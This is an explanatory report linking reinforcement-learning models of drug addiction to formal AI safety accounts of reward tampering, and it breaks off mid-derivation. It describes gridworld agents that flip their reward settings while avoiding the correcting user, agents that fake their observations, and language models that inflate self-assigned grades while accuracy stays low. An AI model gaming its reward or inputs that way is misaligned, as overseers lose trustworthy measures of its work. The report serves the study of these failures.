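# Which part of a reinforcement learner does a drug corrupt? Addiction models and formal accounts of reward tampering

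## The parts of a reinforcement learner that a drug could affect

Computational models of addiction describe the drug user as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This raises the question of which part of the learner the drug changes. It could be the reward the learner receives, its estimates of how good each situation is, its comparison of those estimates with what happens, or its way of telling situations apart. A fault in any of these can make the learner keep returning to the drug, but the faults may differ in whether further learning repairs them and whether the learner has any reason to bring them about. AI safety researchers ask much the same question about artificial agents that interfere with their own reward, which they call reward tampering.

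### States, rewards, values and errors

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes learning as an exchange of three signals between a learner and its environment. The state is the information the learner bases its choice on, the action is that choice, and the reward is a single number the environment sends back. One example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. It receives 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and it has to be rescued. The observed reward is the number that reaches the learner at each step, whatever produced it.

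The learner tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ at 0.9, a reward counts for about 0.35 as much if it comes ten steps later. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. The value function, V, is its stored estimate of the discounted future reward from each state. The robot's low-battery state has a low value even before anything bad happens, because it tends to lead to a rescue.

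The learner has to get these values from experience, and the usual method in models of the brain is temporal-difference learning. Suppose the learner leaves state s, receives reward R and arrives in state s′. It computes a prediction error, δ (delta), and uses the error to correct the old value:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The learner adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the new state, then subtracts its estimate of the old state's value. It raises that estimate if the result is positive, meaning things went better than expected, and lowers it if the result is negative. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. At 0.1, the new estimate is 90% old estimate and 10% new evidence.

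Two features of this rule matter for drugs. First, δ can be large even when the reward is zero. *Value Learning through Reinforcement* (Daw and Tobler, 2014) gives the example of American football, where most plays score no points, but a play that gains unexpected ground still produces a positive error because the team's prospects have improved. Second, the correction relies on V(s′), which is itself an estimate, so a mistaken value in one state spreads to the states that lead there, and then to the states before those. Sutton and Barto report proofs that, for a fixed policy and a small enough learning rate, the estimates still converge on average to the true values. Those proofs assume that the learner uses the real R in the rule and applies the resulting δ.

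### Two paths

In a small example, a learner at a fork can take a food path or a drug path. Each path is a single state that gives a reward of 1 on arrival, and then the trial ends. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and all values start at 0. The policy usually takes the path with the higher value, picks at random when they tie, and occasionally tries the lower-valued one so that both paths keep being visited.

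The numbers depend on a convention about timing. Sutton and Barto discount the value of the new state and leave the reward whole. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, discounts both, since in his model the reward and the new state arrive together, after the time that the learner has spent in the old state. The example follows Redish:

$$\delta = \gamma\,(R + V(s')) - V(s)$$

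The choice makes no substantive difference, because every value under Redish's convention is 0.9 times its counterpart under Sutton and Barto's, where the food path's value would settle at 1.

The end of the trial has a value of 0, so the error on the first trip down the food path is 0.9 × (1 + 0) − 0 = 0.9. On each trip the learner raises its estimate by a tenth of the error, which is the gap remaining between the estimate and 0.9. The first trip raises the estimate to 0.09. On the second trip the error is 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, and the estimate rises to 0.171.

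| Visit to the food path | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.729 | 0.244 |
| 10 | 0.551 | 0.349 | 0.586 |
| 20 | 0.778 | 0.122 | 0.791 |
| 50 | 0.895 | 0.005 | 0.895 |

The value climbs towards 0.9 and the error shrinks towards zero. In Redish's terms, the value function has come to compensate for the reward. The learner still gets a reward of 1 on every trip, but the stored estimate cancels it exactly, so learning stops.

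If the drug does nothing special, the calculation is the same for the drug path as for the other path. Both end at 0.9, and the learner takes them about equally often. The example gives the drug an ordinary reward of its own, as Redish's simulations do on the grounds that early drug use is highly rewarding. So if the learner develops a lasting preference for the drug, something must have changed one of the terms in the calculation.

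### Reward signal and reinforcement signal

By the fiftieth visit, the food path gives a reward of 1 and an error of almost zero. Sutton and Barto call the first quantity the reward signal and the second the reinforcement signal. The reward signal and the environment together define the problem the learner is trying to solve. The reinforcement signal directs the learning algorithm's changes to the values, the policy or the learner's model of the world. The two signals are the same number in some very simple algorithms, but in temporal-difference learning the reinforcement signal is δ, and the reward is only one term in it.

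Everyday talk about "reward" often fails to distinguish these parts. A person who watched only the reinforcement signal would conclude that the food had become worthless by the fiftieth visit, when the learner has only come to expect it. Redish similarly warns that δ is not the same as pleasure.

Sutton and Barto also count the machinery that computes reward as part of the environment, even though in an animal it is inside the body, because it defines the learner's task and so must be beyond the learner's power to change at will. A drug user breaks this assumption, because taking the drug is an available action that alters the machinery between the world and the learning rule. Sutton and Barto doubt that the brain has a single master reward signal, and treat R as a summary of many neural systems that assess sensations and states. A claim that a drug acts on the reward is therefore harder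 to tie to a particular set of cells than a claim about δ, for which neuroscientists have a well-studied candidate.

### Dopamine as the prediction error

The candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. These neurons fire slowly most of the time, with short bursts and pauses that neuroscientists call phasic activity. An older view held that dopamine activity was the reward signal. It goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas, and the rats pressed it over and over. Later work found that stimulating the most effective sites excited dopamine pathways.

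In 1996 Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski proposed instead that phasic dopamine carries the prediction error. They were explaining recordings from monkeys in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, and the two-path example reproduces the pattern in those recordings. An unexpected reward sets off a burst of firing, which corresponds to the error of 0.9 on the first visit. Once the monkey has learned which cue predicts the reward, most of the neurons stop responding to the reward and fire at the cue. In the example, a learner that has learned a value of 0.9 for the food path, and steps onto it from a state with a value of 0, gets an error of 0.9 × (0 + 0.9) − 0 = 0.81 at that step and none when it reaches the food. If the expected reward then fails to come, firing drops below the background rate, and the corresponding error in the example is about −0.9.

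Recordings are more informative when the reward stays fixed and the animal's expectation varies, because a plain reward signal would not change with expectation. Daw and Tobler describe an experiment in which five images signalled a drink with probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The drink was always the same, but it caused a larger burst when the animal had less reason to expect it.

Recordings show that dopamine activity resembles a prediction error, but not that it drives learning. Experimenters tested this using an effect called blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food is already expected and the prediction error is zero. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light-sensitive proteins to trigger dopamine bursts in rats at the moment of the expected reward, and the rats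 then learned about the added cue. Triggering bursts when an expected reward was omitted also kept the rats responding when they would otherwise have stopped. Sutton and Barto regard such experiments as convincing evidence that phasic dopamine acts as a reinforcement signal, but add that none of them shows it to be specifically a temporal-difference error.

In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) count the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They also collect results that the standard theory cannot explain, such as dopamine-dependent learning without reward, and they expect the field either to rework the framework heavily or to abandon it. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call the original theory "probably too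 simple" and argue that a broader notion of prediction error answers several of the challenges, though not all. The classic models of addiction are based on the original theory, so they share its weaknesses.

The hypothesis matters for drugs because, as Daw and Tobler note, essentially all the major drugs of abuse act through the dopamine system. Nicotine, morphine and alcohol activate dopamine neurons directly or indirectly, while cocaine and amphetamine block the reuptake that clears dopamine from the gaps between neurons. If dopamine carries the prediction error δ, rather than reward as the older view held, these drugs would alter δ. In actor–critic algorithms, which store the policy (the actor) separately from the value function (the critic), δ trains both. Sutton and Barto describe a tentative mapping of this scheme onto the striatum, a region deep in the brain, in which dopamine fibres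 reach both the part that may act as the critic and the part that may act as the actor.

The remaining part of the learner is its state representation, its internal classification of the situation it is in. Changing this representation can change the errors the learner computes, even if the rewards and the learning rule stay the same. One proposed fix for a mismatch between the simplest model and the dopamine data relies on this. When a reward comes earlier than usual, the model predicts a burst at once and then a dip at the time when the reward would normally have come, but recordings show only the burst. The fix, by Roland Suri and Schultz, keeps the learning rule and changes the representation so that an early reward cancels the learner's internal countdown to the usual time.

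### Four candidates

Each part that a drug might corrupt has its own symbol in the update rule.

- The reward input, R: the drug inflates the observed reward, and the rest of the learner works normally on a number that is too high.
- The prediction error, δ: the drug adds to the error directly, as in Redish's model, where no change in the values can cancel the addition.
- The stored values, V: the drug distorts the values or the habits that the learner has built up, a reading close to the one that *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a dominant approach, in which addiction is a maladaptive state of the habit-learning system.
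- The state representation, s: the drug, or a long history of taking it, changes how the learner classifies its situation, so that it consults and corrects the value of the wrong state.

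## How wireheading and reward tampering are defined for artificial agents

AI safety researchers have their own lists of the places where a learner's reward can go wrong. They wrote these lists for machines, whose designers can say what reward the machine ought to get. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, first released in 2019) gives the most detailed account.

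### Intended and implemented reward

Everitt and colleagues call everything that produces the observed reward the "reward process". It usually includes an implemented reward function, which is typically a computer program that turns information about the world into the observed reward. It also includes some way of gathering that information, such as a camera, and perhaps a way for the user to update the program. The intended reward is what the agent would receive if this process worked as the designer meant.

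To compare the two, they write one reward formula, R, with adjustable settings, Θ:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta_*)$$

Here S_t is the state of the world at step t. Θ_t denotes the settings in force at that step, which produce the observed reward R_t, and Θ_* denotes the settings the designer intended. Θ_t has a time index because the user may correct the settings and the agent's actions may alter them. The observed reward can therefore rise while the rest of the world stays the same.

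Some influence on the settings is legitimate. The user assumes certain conditions hold, for example that the agent leaves the program alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. While they hold, the user hopes that the implemented reward function will come to match the intended one. Reward function tampering occurs when the agent influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

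Everitt and colleagues use a two-part test for whether an agent has a reason to tamper. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. A robot that can repaint its own casing meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if its reward depends on the casing's colour. To apply the test, they draw diagrams in which arrows run from the agent's actions, through the things those actions affect, to the rewards. If no path of arrows from an action to a reward passes through an item, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence that item. A path through the item shows only that the agent may have such a goal. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing it.

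### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a gridworld, a grid of square tiles on which the agent moves one step at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward function starts out reversed, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. One tile represents the user, who corrects both values when the agent steps there. Two other tiles each hold one of the values, and the agent flips a value between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile.

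| In the goal area | Initial function (rock +1, diamond −1) | Intended function (rock −1, diamond +1) | Function after tampering (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximises its observed reward will set both values to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds. The quickest way is to step once on the diamond setting and stay away from the user, who would turn the rock setting back to −1. With one of each object in the goal area, the agent then observes a reward of 2 at every step, when the intended reward is 0. This violates both of the designer's conditions, that the agent should not walk around the user or visit the tiles that hold the settings.

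Everitt and colleagues hold that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard Markov decision process, the usual formal description of a learner's task. Such a process lists the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. In that description, stepping on a tile that makes later rewards larger is ordinary good play, like picking up a key that opens a treasure room. Under their definition, calling it tampering requires two judgements from outside the mathematics, one that the tile is part of the reward function and another that the designer meant the agent to leave it alone.

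In the second kind of tampering, the reward function stays as the designer wrote it, but the agent feeds it false information. Everitt and colleagues model this input tampering with a changeable observation function, O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t), which determines what information about the world reaches the reward function. This function can change harmlessly, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering begins when the agent pushes the relationship between the world and its observations outside the range the designer allowed for. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

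In the gridworld version, the agent and the reward function share a view of four nearby tiles, and the reward is the number of diamonds this view shows in the goal area. When the agent steps on a special tile, a fake diamond appears in the view and moves with the agent, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. Another tile adds a fake rock in the same way, and adding a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by returning to the diamond tile until its whole view shows diamonds and then going to the goal area, without having to move a real diamond.

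An agent that has covered its lens can no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that this loss of sight weakens the incentive to cover the lens only when the agent and the reward function share their observations. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool that camera and still see.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They define a delusion box as any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its inputs from the environment. The inputs pass through the box before reaching the agent, and as part of each action the agent chooses the program the box runs. The initial program passes the inputs on unchanged.

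They considered four idealised agents. The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as one of its inputs, so it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 for ever. It does not know at the outset that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau work out how sure it has to be. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P × 1, since the agent gets the full reward if the box is real. Ignoring the box is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box. The first quantity exceeds the second when

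$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

and the agent starts using the box by that point at the latest. If it expects 0.5 from ordinary life, it will use the box once it is two-thirds sure. If it expects 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91.

A goal-seeking agent, which tries to reach a certain pattern of observations, uses the box whenever faking the pattern takes fewer steps than achieving the goal. A prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a predictable stream of observations. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from fake inputs.

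Ring and Orseau compare this with drug use. The reinforcement-learning agent makes a choice like a drug user's, but it overwrites only the reward and can still reason and receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their view of the world, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to the human case. They also find that if the environment can alter the agent's code, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves, under certain conditions, exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Its reward is secured, so it only has to stay intact to keep collecting it. By contrast, Everitt and colleagues report that Olds and Milner's rats even forgot to eat and sleep.

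### Corrupt reward without a culprit

In both of these accounts the agent acts on its own reward or its own inputs. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had earlier set out a more general problem in which the fault can have any cause. Each state s has a true reward, their term for the intended reward, and a corruption function C turns it into the observed one:

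$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The dot marks the true reward and the hat marks the observed reward. The function C maps one to the other, and in most states it changes nothing. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C turns every true reward into the maximum. For addiction, the corrupt state could be having taken a drug. Wireheading is one of several kinds of reward corruption. Another is the case of a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points while losing every race.

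They then prove that no agent can count on doing well if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the truth, and every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each possible world with one that looks the same to the learner but has the true rewards reversed.

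Suppose a learner observes a reward of 0.5 from food and 1 from a drug. These observations could come from either of two worlds. In one, the drug's true reward is 0 and corruption raises the observed reward to 1. In the other, the drug's true reward is 1. Food's true reward is 0.5 in both. A learner that always takes the drug averages a true reward of 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, while one that always takes food averages 0.5 in each. Every policy averages 0.5 across the two worlds, so the learner can't work out which policy is better from observed reward alone, however much experience it has. It needs other information, such as a guarantee from the designers that certain states are free of corruption.

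### Names for the places where things go wrong

Later authors divided the territory more finely. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, consider agents that are part of the world they act on and can therefore reach their own machinery. They find six places to interfere:

- the reward signal
- the reward function
- the observation signal
- the observation function
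- the agent's beliefs
- the rule by which it updates its beliefs

They use "wireheading" for interference at any of the six points. Which kinds of interference increase an agent's reward depends on the agent's design. An agent gains nothing by changing its observations if its reward comes straight from the state of the world. If its reward depends on its observations, it has an incentive to fake them, and if its reward depends on its beliefs, it may have an incentive to edit them.

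Majha and colleagues simulated the first four in small gridworlds. A blue tile gave the agent a chance to interfere, in one version by replacing the reward signal with a number of about 10^16. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently interfered, while those with less computing power did not always find the opportunity.

Leo Gao's post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* divides the subject into four:

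- Specification gaming: the agent gets a high reward from the reward function by arranging the world in a way its creators did not want.
- Reward function input tampering: the agent gives the function the inputs it would get from a desirable world.
- Reward function tampering: the agent changes the function.
- Wireheading: the agent acts directly on the reward signal that goes into the learning algorithm.

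Gao describes the first category as caring about the real world in the wrong way, and the other three as ways of not caring about it. This report uses "wireheading" in the sense of Gao's fourth category.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use "wireheading" in yet another way, to mean control of the observation channel, the route by which the reward function learns what happened. They prove that if some action always yields the maximum observed reward, and honest work always yields less on average, the best policy for observed reward is to take that action every time. They also trained two modestly sized language models on three tasks, in some cases letting the models grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward, one model's reward on a summarising task rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with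 an accuracy of about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward.

How we classify the self-marking models' behavior also depends on where we draw the boundaries. If the reward function is a device that reads the model's mark and passes it on, the model is feeding it a false input. If the mark is the reward, the model is setting its own reward signal, which is wireheading in Gao's sense.

### Where these authors put drugs

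| Source | Drug or comparable case | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Brain electrodes, hedonic drugs | Reward function tampering |
| Everitt and colleagues | Virtual reality | Input tampering |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Dopamine agonists | Wireheading |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Meditation | Reward function tampering |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Virtual reality | Input tampering |
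| Majha and colleagues | Electrodes, hedonic drugs | Direct increase in pleasure or reward |
| Ring and Orseau | Human drug use | Partly like a delusion box |

Everitt and colleagues differ from Gao on drugs mostly in vocabulary. They use "reward function tampering" for tampering with either the function's code or its output, and say that other authors call this wireheading. Gao separates the two and classifies drugs as tampering with the output. All three sources that classify drugs treat them as raising the reward directly.

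None of them uses pharmacology to support the point. Everitt and colleagues write only that hedonic drugs "can also be seen as" directly increasing pleasure or reward, and Gao gives dopamine agonists (drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors) as an example without elaborating. That example fits the older theory in which dopamine is the reward. If dopamine instead carries the prediction error, an agonist acts later, inside the learning algorithm, and none of these schemes has a category for that.

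### Who sets a brain's intended reward

A robot's intended reward comes from its designer, but a person has no designer in that sense. Without an intended reward, nobody can say that a drug has moved the observed reward away from it.

Evolution is the obvious substitute for a designer. On this view, the brain's reward system exists because it steered our ancestors towards food, mates and safety, and a drug produces the signal without the benefit. Everitt and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that people build virtual reality partly to "fool" their reward functions into registering more interesting circumstances. By this standard a drug corrupts the reward system, but so do artificial sweeteners, which give the reward of sugar without the calories, and contraception, which separates the reward of sex from reproduction. Most people do not regard either as a malfunction. Evolution also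 had no goals, so its "intention" is biologists' reconstruction of what the reward system did in the past.

A second option is to use the person's considered preferences as the standard, meaning what they would want after reflection or would choose for themselves in advance. This fits the way people talk about addiction, since many users want to stop. It also distinguishes cases that an evolutionary standard treats alike. Someone who meditates to care less about status deliberately changes their own reward function, and a patient who takes morphine after surgery makes a sensible choice. Majha and colleagues see a related problem in their own definition, which would count an agent that repairs a badly made reward function as a wireheader.

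But this makes the same person both the agent and the user. In the gridworld, the user's correction is trustworthy because the user stands on a separate tile, out of the agent's control. A person's considered preferences come from the same brain that the drug acts on, and long use may change them. If someone endorses their drug use after ten years of it, the standard may give different answers for their present self and the self that started using. Choosing between those answers requires a further judgement about which self to trust.

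The remaining possibility is that nothing supplies an intended reward, so a person has only the reward they observe. Whatever they pursue is then what they value. The mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues (2017) show that observed reward cannot rule this out, because a person would observe the same high reward if the drug really were that good.

### Addiction with nothing corrupted

Economists have a well-known theory of this kind. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claim that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that people look ahead and maximise stable preferences. Their model has a person dividing income between an addictive good, c, and everything else, y. Past use of the good builds up a stock of what they call consumption capital, here written K, which fades at a rate d. Leaving out the money a person might spend to run the stock down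 faster, the person chooses a lifetime plan to maximise

$$U = \int_0^T e^{-\sigma t}\,u\big(y(t),\,c(t),\,K(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = c(t) - d\,K(t)$$

where σ is impatience, the rate at which future satisfaction loses weight. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers both satisfaction and earnings. The person knows this and treats the future damage as part of the good's price.

Becker and Murphy define a person as potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. For this to happen, past use has to make the next dose more attractive, and by enough to outweigh the rising cost of future harm. In the simplest version of the model, the condition is

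$$(\sigma + 2d)\,\alpha_{cK} > -\alpha_{KK}$$

where α_cK measures how much past use adds to the appeal of present use, and −α_KK measures how steeply the damage mounts as the stock grows. Impatient people meet the condition more easily, and so do people for whom the effects of past use wear off quickly. If the effect is strong enough, there is a critical level of past use. Below it a person drifts towards abstinence, and above it their use keeps climbing. A stressful event such as a divorce can therefore start a lasting addiction.

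No part of this person is faulty. The function u never changes, and the drug alters only K, which is an input to u. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, K belongs to the state of the world and the settings Θ stay fixed, so there is no tampering. Someone else could include K in Θ and say that the drug has rewritten the user's reward function, and the behaviour would be identical under both descriptions. As in the gridworld, whether a change counts as tampering depends on which part of the world someone labels as the reward function.

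Becker and Murphy's notion of rationality is also weak by their own account, because it allows a person to ignore the future almost entirely. Still, economists can test their theory. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, identify its key prediction as a response of present consumption to future prices. They found earlier evidence for this very fragile, so they built a new test from American states that had passed a cigarette tax increase not yet in force. Consumption fell after the announcement. So smokers do look ahead, which a learner that relied only on values stored from past experience would not do. But the result cannot show that their preferences are sound, since a person could plan carefully around a craving that a drug has distorted. Gruber and Köszegi also point out that if addicts choose correctly for themselves, as the theory holds, a government should regulate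 addictive goods only for the harm they do to others.

Redish sets his theory against rational addiction and calls addiction "inherently irrational". He takes rational addiction to imply that drug use is about as sensitive to cost as the pursuit of natural rewards, whereas his model implies that drug use becomes less sensitive to cost the longer it continues. He cites studies in which drug use was less sensitive to price than the pursuit of natural rewards was. These studies only partly support him, because his distinctive claim is that the gap widens with experience.

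In Redish's model, the drug adds to the prediction error but leaves the reward R unchanged. This addition eventually outweighs the rewards, and the learner chooses a smaller R over a larger one. Redish can therefore call the choice irrational by the standard of the learner's own rewards, without appealing to evolution or to the user's considered preferences. If a drug instead inflates R itself, a learner that prefers the drug is maximising its reward correctly, and calling that a mistake requires a standard from outside the learner.

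## The view that a drug is a false reward

The simplest account of addiction is that the drug inflates the observed reward. The learner then returns to the drug, as it does to food, because it has learned to expect a large reward. Much of the support comes from animals that work for a drug, or for electrical stimulation of the brain, much as hungry animals work for food.

### Working for a current

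James Olds first noticed the effect when a rat with an electrode in its brain kept returning to the part of an open enclosure where he had last given it a shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner (1954) then ran the lever-pressing experiment reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that over two days the rats had three hours in which the lever delivered current and half an hour in which it did nothing, and the experimenters compared how much they pressed in each period. At some sites the rats pressed more when the current was on, at others they avoided it, and at many it made no difference. Olds and Milner described their control over the rats at the best sites as "extreme".

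Rats might press a lever for brain stimulation out of some compulsion, without wanting the current, so Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, also described tests outside the lever box. In one, rats that had gone 24 hours without food ran a maze, some for food and some for the current. The current group learned almost as fast as the food group and by the end ran just as fast. On the first run of each day, before receiving any current, the current group took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They were running to the goal from memory, as a learner with a stored value would.

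In another test, a rat got three stimulations at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at a second lever. The experimenters increased the shock until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats put up with more pain for the stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did for food, and in some cases Olds judged the drive for stimulation to be at least twice as strong.

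Only some of these rewards wore off. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access all day.

Olds also found that a drug could reduce the reward at particular sites. Chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser, stopped pressing in a rat with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus but hardly affected it in a rat whose electrode was further forward. Since the second rat still pressed, the drug had not simply made rats unable to move.

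This shows that something other than a natural reward can reinforce behavior as a natural reward does. It is less clear that the current acts on R. Stimulation at the best sites excites dopamine pathways, so it may have been raising δ instead. A rat would press the lever in either case.

### Food and money against cocaine

If a drug is only a large reward, an animal should prefer a larger one. Redish cites several studies in which alternatives compete with cocaine. In Carroll, Lac and Nygaard's *A concurrently available nondrug reinforcer prevents the acquisition or decreases the maintenance*, 55 rats could press a lever for intravenous cocaine or saline and could also drink a sweet mixture of glucose and saccharin. As the title states, access to the drink kept rats from taking up cocaine or reduced their use of it. The drink was itself partly a false reward, since saccharin is an artificial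 sweetener.

In another study, monkeys chose between injections of cocaine and food. They chose the drug more often when the dose was larger, and less often when they were offered more food. People make similar trade-offs. In *Alternative reinforcer response cost impacts cocaine choice in humans*, seven cocaine users who were not seeking treatment sampled a dose and then made eight choices between that dose and 25 US cents. The cocaine always required 100 responses, while the money required anywhere from 1 to 1,000. They chose cocaine more often when the dose was higher, and less often when the money took less work than the drug. Redish suggests that the same trade-off may explain why vouchers have some success in treating addiction.

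These results count against the idea that a drug takes over choice completely. They do not favour a false reward over a false prediction error, because Redish's model also predicts that a large enough alternative reward will compete with the drug. The two accounts differ on whether that alternative must grow to keep competing as drug use continues.

### A false bonus on the drug path

Suppose that the drug path gives the same reward of 1 as the food path, and that the drug adds a false bonus of 0.5. The intended reward is 1 and the observed reward is 1.5. With the discount still at 0.9, the error on arrival is

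$$\delta = 0.9 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0) - V$$

and the value stops changing when this reaches zero, at 1.35.

| Visit to the drug path | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 1.215 | 0.257 |
| 10 | 0.827 | 0.523 | 0.879 |
| 20 | 1.168 | 0.182 | 1.186 |
| 50 | 1.342 | 0.008 | 1.343 |

Every number is one and a half times its counterpart on the food path. The bonus is compensable, meaning the value function can learn to cancel it as it does an ordinary reward. The learner then learns nothing from a fully expected dose, which on this view should block learning about an added cue just as expected food does.

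The learner now prefers the drug, by 1.35 to 0.9. It returns to food only if the food reward rises above 1.5. At 1.6, for example, the value of the food path climbs from 0.9 towards 1.44 and passes 1.35 on the eighteenth visit. A learner that tries its less favoured path one time in ten would need about 180 trials to make those visits. Ordinary learning produces this delay, though an observer might well take it for compulsion.

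The threshold stays at 1.5 however long the learner has been taking the drug. If something cancelled the bonus, the next visit would give an error of 0.9 − 1.35 = −0.45, and the value would fall back to 0.9. So the learner still learns correctly, even though it is wrong about what the drug is worth.

The harm is also limited. While the food reward is 1, the learner loses nothing by taking the drug, since the intended reward is the same on both paths. If the food reward rises to 1.2, the learner still chooses the drug (1.35 against 1.08) and loses 0.2 of intended reward on each trip. Once its values have settled, it never loses more than 0.5 per trip by preferring the drug, because it would choose any alternative whose intended reward was higher by more than that.

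A false bonus can explain why drug use is less sensitive to cost than the pursuit of food, as the studies Redish cites found. Suppose each path now carries a cost of 0.3. The net reward from food falls by 30%, from 1 to 0.7, while the net observed reward from the drug falls by 20%, from 1.5 to 1.2. If effort follows reward, the cost will reduce drug use proportionally less than the pursuit of food. But a fixed bonus cannot explain Redish's further claim that this sensitivity keeps falling with use.

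### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to produce addiction in an artificial learner playing Snake. In this game, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself, so the game gets harder as the snake eats. They added a second item, the drug, which gives k times the reward of a seed and makes the snake u cells longer.

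The grid was 8 by 8, the snake started 4 cells long, and each seed gave a reward of 20. The learner used Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that stores a value for each action in each state. Its discount factor was 0.9, and at first it chose actions almost entirely at random.

| Setting | Reward for a drug | Growth from a drug | Drug reward per cell of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (k = 0, u = 0) | 0 | 0 | none |
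| k = 1.5, u = 4 | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| k = 6, u = 8 | 120 | 8 | 15 |

A seed gives 20 points per cell of growth, more than the drug does in either setting. The snake has only 60 cells to grow into, so a perfect player maximizing total score would eat only seeds and score 1,200.

Behzadan and colleagues trained learners in each setting 20 times, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran 100 tests. Both groups with a rewarding drug levelled off at significantly lower scores than the baseline learners, and the k = 6 group scored higher than the k = 1.5 group. In the tests, these two groups ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. The baseline learners ate mostly seeds and ran into the drug only by accident.

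This is weak evidence of addiction, since an addicted learner should pass up seeds to get the drug. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that their learners had settled into a mediocre routine, which more exploration could fix. The comparison with the baseline is also uneven. A baseline drug has no effect, while the other drugs use up the snake's room four or eight times as fast as a seed, so the harder game may explain part of the gap in scores.

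In Behzadan and colleagues' model, the drug is a reward of k × 20 that enters the update as part of R, with no separate drug term. The stored value of eating it can settle at that reward plus the discounted value of what follows, which returns the error δ to zero. The learned values can therefore cancel the drug's effect on δ, although Behzadan and colleagues say that they extend Redish's model and repeat his hypothesis that no change in the values can do this.

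They also derive a condition that is supposed to guarantee addiction, by which they mean that the learner prefers the drug even though the state after it is worth less than the state after a seed. Write r for the reward from a seed and V_seed for the value of the state that follows it. Even if the state after the drug were worth nothing, the drug would win whenever

$$\frac{(k-1)\,r}{\gamma} > V_{\text{seed}}$$

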